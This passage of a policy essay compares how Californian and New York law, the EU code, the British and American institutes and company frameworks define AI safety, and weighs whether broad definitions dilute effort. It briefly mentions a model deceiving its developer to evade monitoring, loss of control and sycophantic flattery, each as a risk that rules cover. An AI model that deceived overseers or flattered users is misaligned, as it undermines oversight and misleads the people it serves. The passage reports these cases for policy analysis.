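California's law therefore limits the severity, kind and route of the harm it covers. The hypothetical software that misreads scans and kills 500 people a year falls outside the law both because no single incident kills more than 50 people and because misreading a scan isn't on the list.

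Developers have to report less serious events too. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that injures one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. British offshore law similarly covers gas leaks that could have killed someone. Milder events like these can warn of catastrophes, so even lawmakers who care only about catastrophes have reason to collect reports of them.

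New York's RAISE Act has had nearly the same definition as California's law only since March 2026. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used a threshold of 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment then brought it into line with California's, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The states wanted similar rules, and nothing about AI catastrophes had changed in those three months. Consistency is a sensible reason to choose a number, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

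| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The same |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
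| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law as well, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define dangerous capabilities, assess them and reduce the risk. The state can fine developers that don't follow their frameworks. The law doesn't require a safety case or set a maximum acceptable risk, and each developer chooses its own thresholds.

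The four cases from the start of this discussion come out quite differently under these laws:

| Case | AI Act, high-risk products | EU code for general-purpose models | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Covered from December 2027 | Developer must consider discrimination but may decide it isn't systemic | Not covered |
| Fatal misdiagnosis | Covered if the software counts as high-risk | Developer must consider public health but may decide the risk isn't systemic | Not covered |
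| Help with a bioweapon | Usually not covered | Must assess | Covered |
| Loss of control | Usually not covered | Must assess | Covered if it could reach the threshold in one incident |

Of the cases involving death, the misdiagnosis least clearly counts as a safety issue. Medical device law applies to diagnostic software, but a general-purpose chatbot that reassures someone with chest pain may not count as a medical device.

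### The British and American institutes

Government institutes have more freedom than regulators to choose what they study, and both the British and American institutes have narrowed their work. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

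The new remit also covers everyday harms such as fraud, which the government mentioned along with child sexual abuse, weapons and cyberattacks. The government set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The word "security" mainly shifted the emphasis towards deliberate wrongdoing of any scale, although the institute has kept working on loss of control.

The American institute started with a broader remit, which Albergotti described in 2024 as covering everything from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would now test models under voluntary agreements with companies, focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist what the Commerce Department called burdensome regulation abroad.

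The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) had already separated safety from fairness. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is "safe", meaning that the system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Another is "fair – with harmful bias managed". The others cover reliability, security, accountability, explainability and privacy. A hiring tool can be safe but unfair by these definitions, though NIST asks organisations to consider both characteristics and to be open about trade-offs between them.

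### What companies measure and what can stop a release

AI companies usually describe a new model in a system card and set the conditions for releasing it in a separate safety framework. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 covers many everyday harms. It includes results on flattery, false statements, deception, health questions and performance in different languages, as well as a test of whether the model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer.

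The rules for holding back a model are much narrower. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution, and added safeguards. A bad score on the stereotype test has no consequence under the framework.

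Everyday harms can still stop a release in other ways. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because users in small trials seemed to like it. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, but did not list bias. This suggests that a company with a narrow framework may still act on mild harms, at least when many users notice them. An outcry is less likely when a model disadvantages people without their noticing.

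Other companies' frameworks are similarly narrow. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas of risk, usually from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Most don't explain why they chose these and left others out.

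OpenAI and Meta say they include a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A biased hiring tool would meet the first two criteria. It would fail "net new", because employers discriminated long before AI, and probably the last, because an employer can correct its shortlist. These criteria state more precisely the argument that developers can fix everyday harms afterwards. But Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains how the risks it excludes fail the criteria.

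NVIDIA's framework is an exception because it lists unlawful discrimination at scale along with cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, differs from most developers by leaving out some catastrophic risks, namely autonomous and self-replicating AI, because it considers the research on how likely these are to cause harm immature. Cohere scored 8%, the lowest of the twelve, and NVIDIA scored 16%, near the median of 18%. These scores are weak evidence of whether a broad scope works, because the criteria were designed for catastrophic risks and Cohere's low score has many causes besides its choice of risks.

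The scores weaken the idea that a narrow scope leads to thorough work. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Companies often wrote "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Almost no company had a process for finding kinds of risk that weren't already on its list. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

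There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, not system cards, so they may have underrated companies that do more than their frameworks promise. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that they scored. Its newer risk reports again focus on catastrophic risks, and METR's review of the August report assessed only those risks.

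### Does a wide label invite political attack?

People who want a narrow meaning of safety predict that a broad one will attract political opponents and divide effort among too many problems. Albergotti reported both worries in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wanted different names for preventing extinction and for making banks' lending decisions fair. Around the same time, Google's Gemini image generator was ridiculed for depicting America's founding fathers as Black, and some advocates feared that the ridicule would damage AI safety work in general. The investor Mike Solana was already accusing people who care about diversity of benefiting from the confusion of terms.

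Events in 2025 partly support the prediction. Both governments dropped social harms such as bias from their institutes' work but kept weapons and cyberattacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

The claim that the British and American institutes lost the word "safety" from their names because they used it too broadly does not fit the evidence well. In Albergotti's article, Alondra Nelson said the British institute had narrowed safety to technical issues with future advanced systems, while the American approach stayed broad. If breadth were the main problem, the British institute should have been more likely to keep the word, yet both lost it within four months of each other. A change of government in Washington and a wish in both countries to encourage the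 AI industry probably mattered more.

Narrow laws have also met plenty of opposition. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with mass casualties, in 2024. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name, but Davis Wright Tremaine note that the order also offers several ways to challenge laws like the RAISE Act. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opponents of regulation seem to have an extra objection to rules about discrimination, but they also oppose laws that leave discrimination out.

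NIST's separate headings for safety and fairness may have made the attack on fairness easier, because a government can delete one characteristic and leave "safe" untouched. That may reassure people who worry mainly about catastrophes, but people who worry about bias could reasonably see it as a reason to keep fairness and safety together.

There is less evidence on whether defining safety broadly dilutes effort. The British institute would be a good test case because it changed its remit without closing. If its records showed that staff moved from work on bias to work on weapons after February 2025, and then found more dangerous flaws in models, that would support the prediction. If few staff had worked on bias, dropping it would have freed little time.

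### Does a narrow label leave everyday harms unattended?

Legislators in the United States who limited a frontier-model safety law to catastrophe were evidently still able to write laws on other harms from AI. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the RAISE Act as unusual because most state AI laws and bills are about bias, discrimination and decisions that affect consumers. In California, rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems came into force in October 2025, and a separate law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

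A separate law helps only if people follow it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The law largely let employers decide this for themselves, so outsiders couldn't tell which ones were breaking it. The law dealt only with discrimination and still failed, so a broader definition of safety would not obviously have helped. An official with the power to ask employers what software they use might have prevented the failure.

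Events in the EU also support the prediction. The experts moved discrimination off the main list partly because other rules would cover it, but legislators then postponed the most relevant ones. Nobody seems to have planned the resulting gap. It could have been smaller if the code had followed the engineering practice of recording who accepts a hazard transferred to another project, and when. Discrimination would then have stayed on the main list until the product rules took effect.

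Companies' documents are a milder case of the same problem. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for stereotypes but had not named a score that would have delayed the release, so outsiders have no standard to hold it to.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics also argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

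Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be. If the critics were right, people who had read about existential risks should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

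Reading about extinction raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment and by 0.25 in their third. The rating of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 respectively, though the increase in the third experiment was no longer significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

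In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment didn't reproduce this drop; it found a rise of 0.11, with a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 based on the reported *p*-value. A small distraction effect therefore remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

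The experiments can't show what happens to budgets or laws. Participants can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but money a funder spends on bioweapons research can't also be spent on bias. The participants were also members of the public who answered straight after reading a few headlines. Legislators, who decide how much parliamentary time each subject gets, might respond differently after hearing about extinction from well-funded campaigners for years. Discrimination did lose its place beside loss of control in the EU code, but this is weak evidence of distraction because the drafters gave a legal reason for the change.

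Campaigners who worry about catastrophes may have their own reason to talk about everyday harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and Scala, two of the four authors, work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risks, so they have an interest in the answer. Even if they are right about what gets people's attention, a voter worried about jobs may ask for retraining programmes instead of limits on frontier models.

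To find out whether attention to one kind of harm takes resources from the other, researchers would need records of how large funders awarded grants, how government institutes assigned staff and how much time legislatures spent on each subject. They could look for changes after events such as the May 2023 statement in which leading scientists and company heads compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If spending on bias fell below its earlier trend while total spending on AI risks stayed the same, critics who say that catastrophic risks draw resources away from everyday harms would have a much stronger case. If spending on both kinds of harm grew, the competition would matter less than either side fears.
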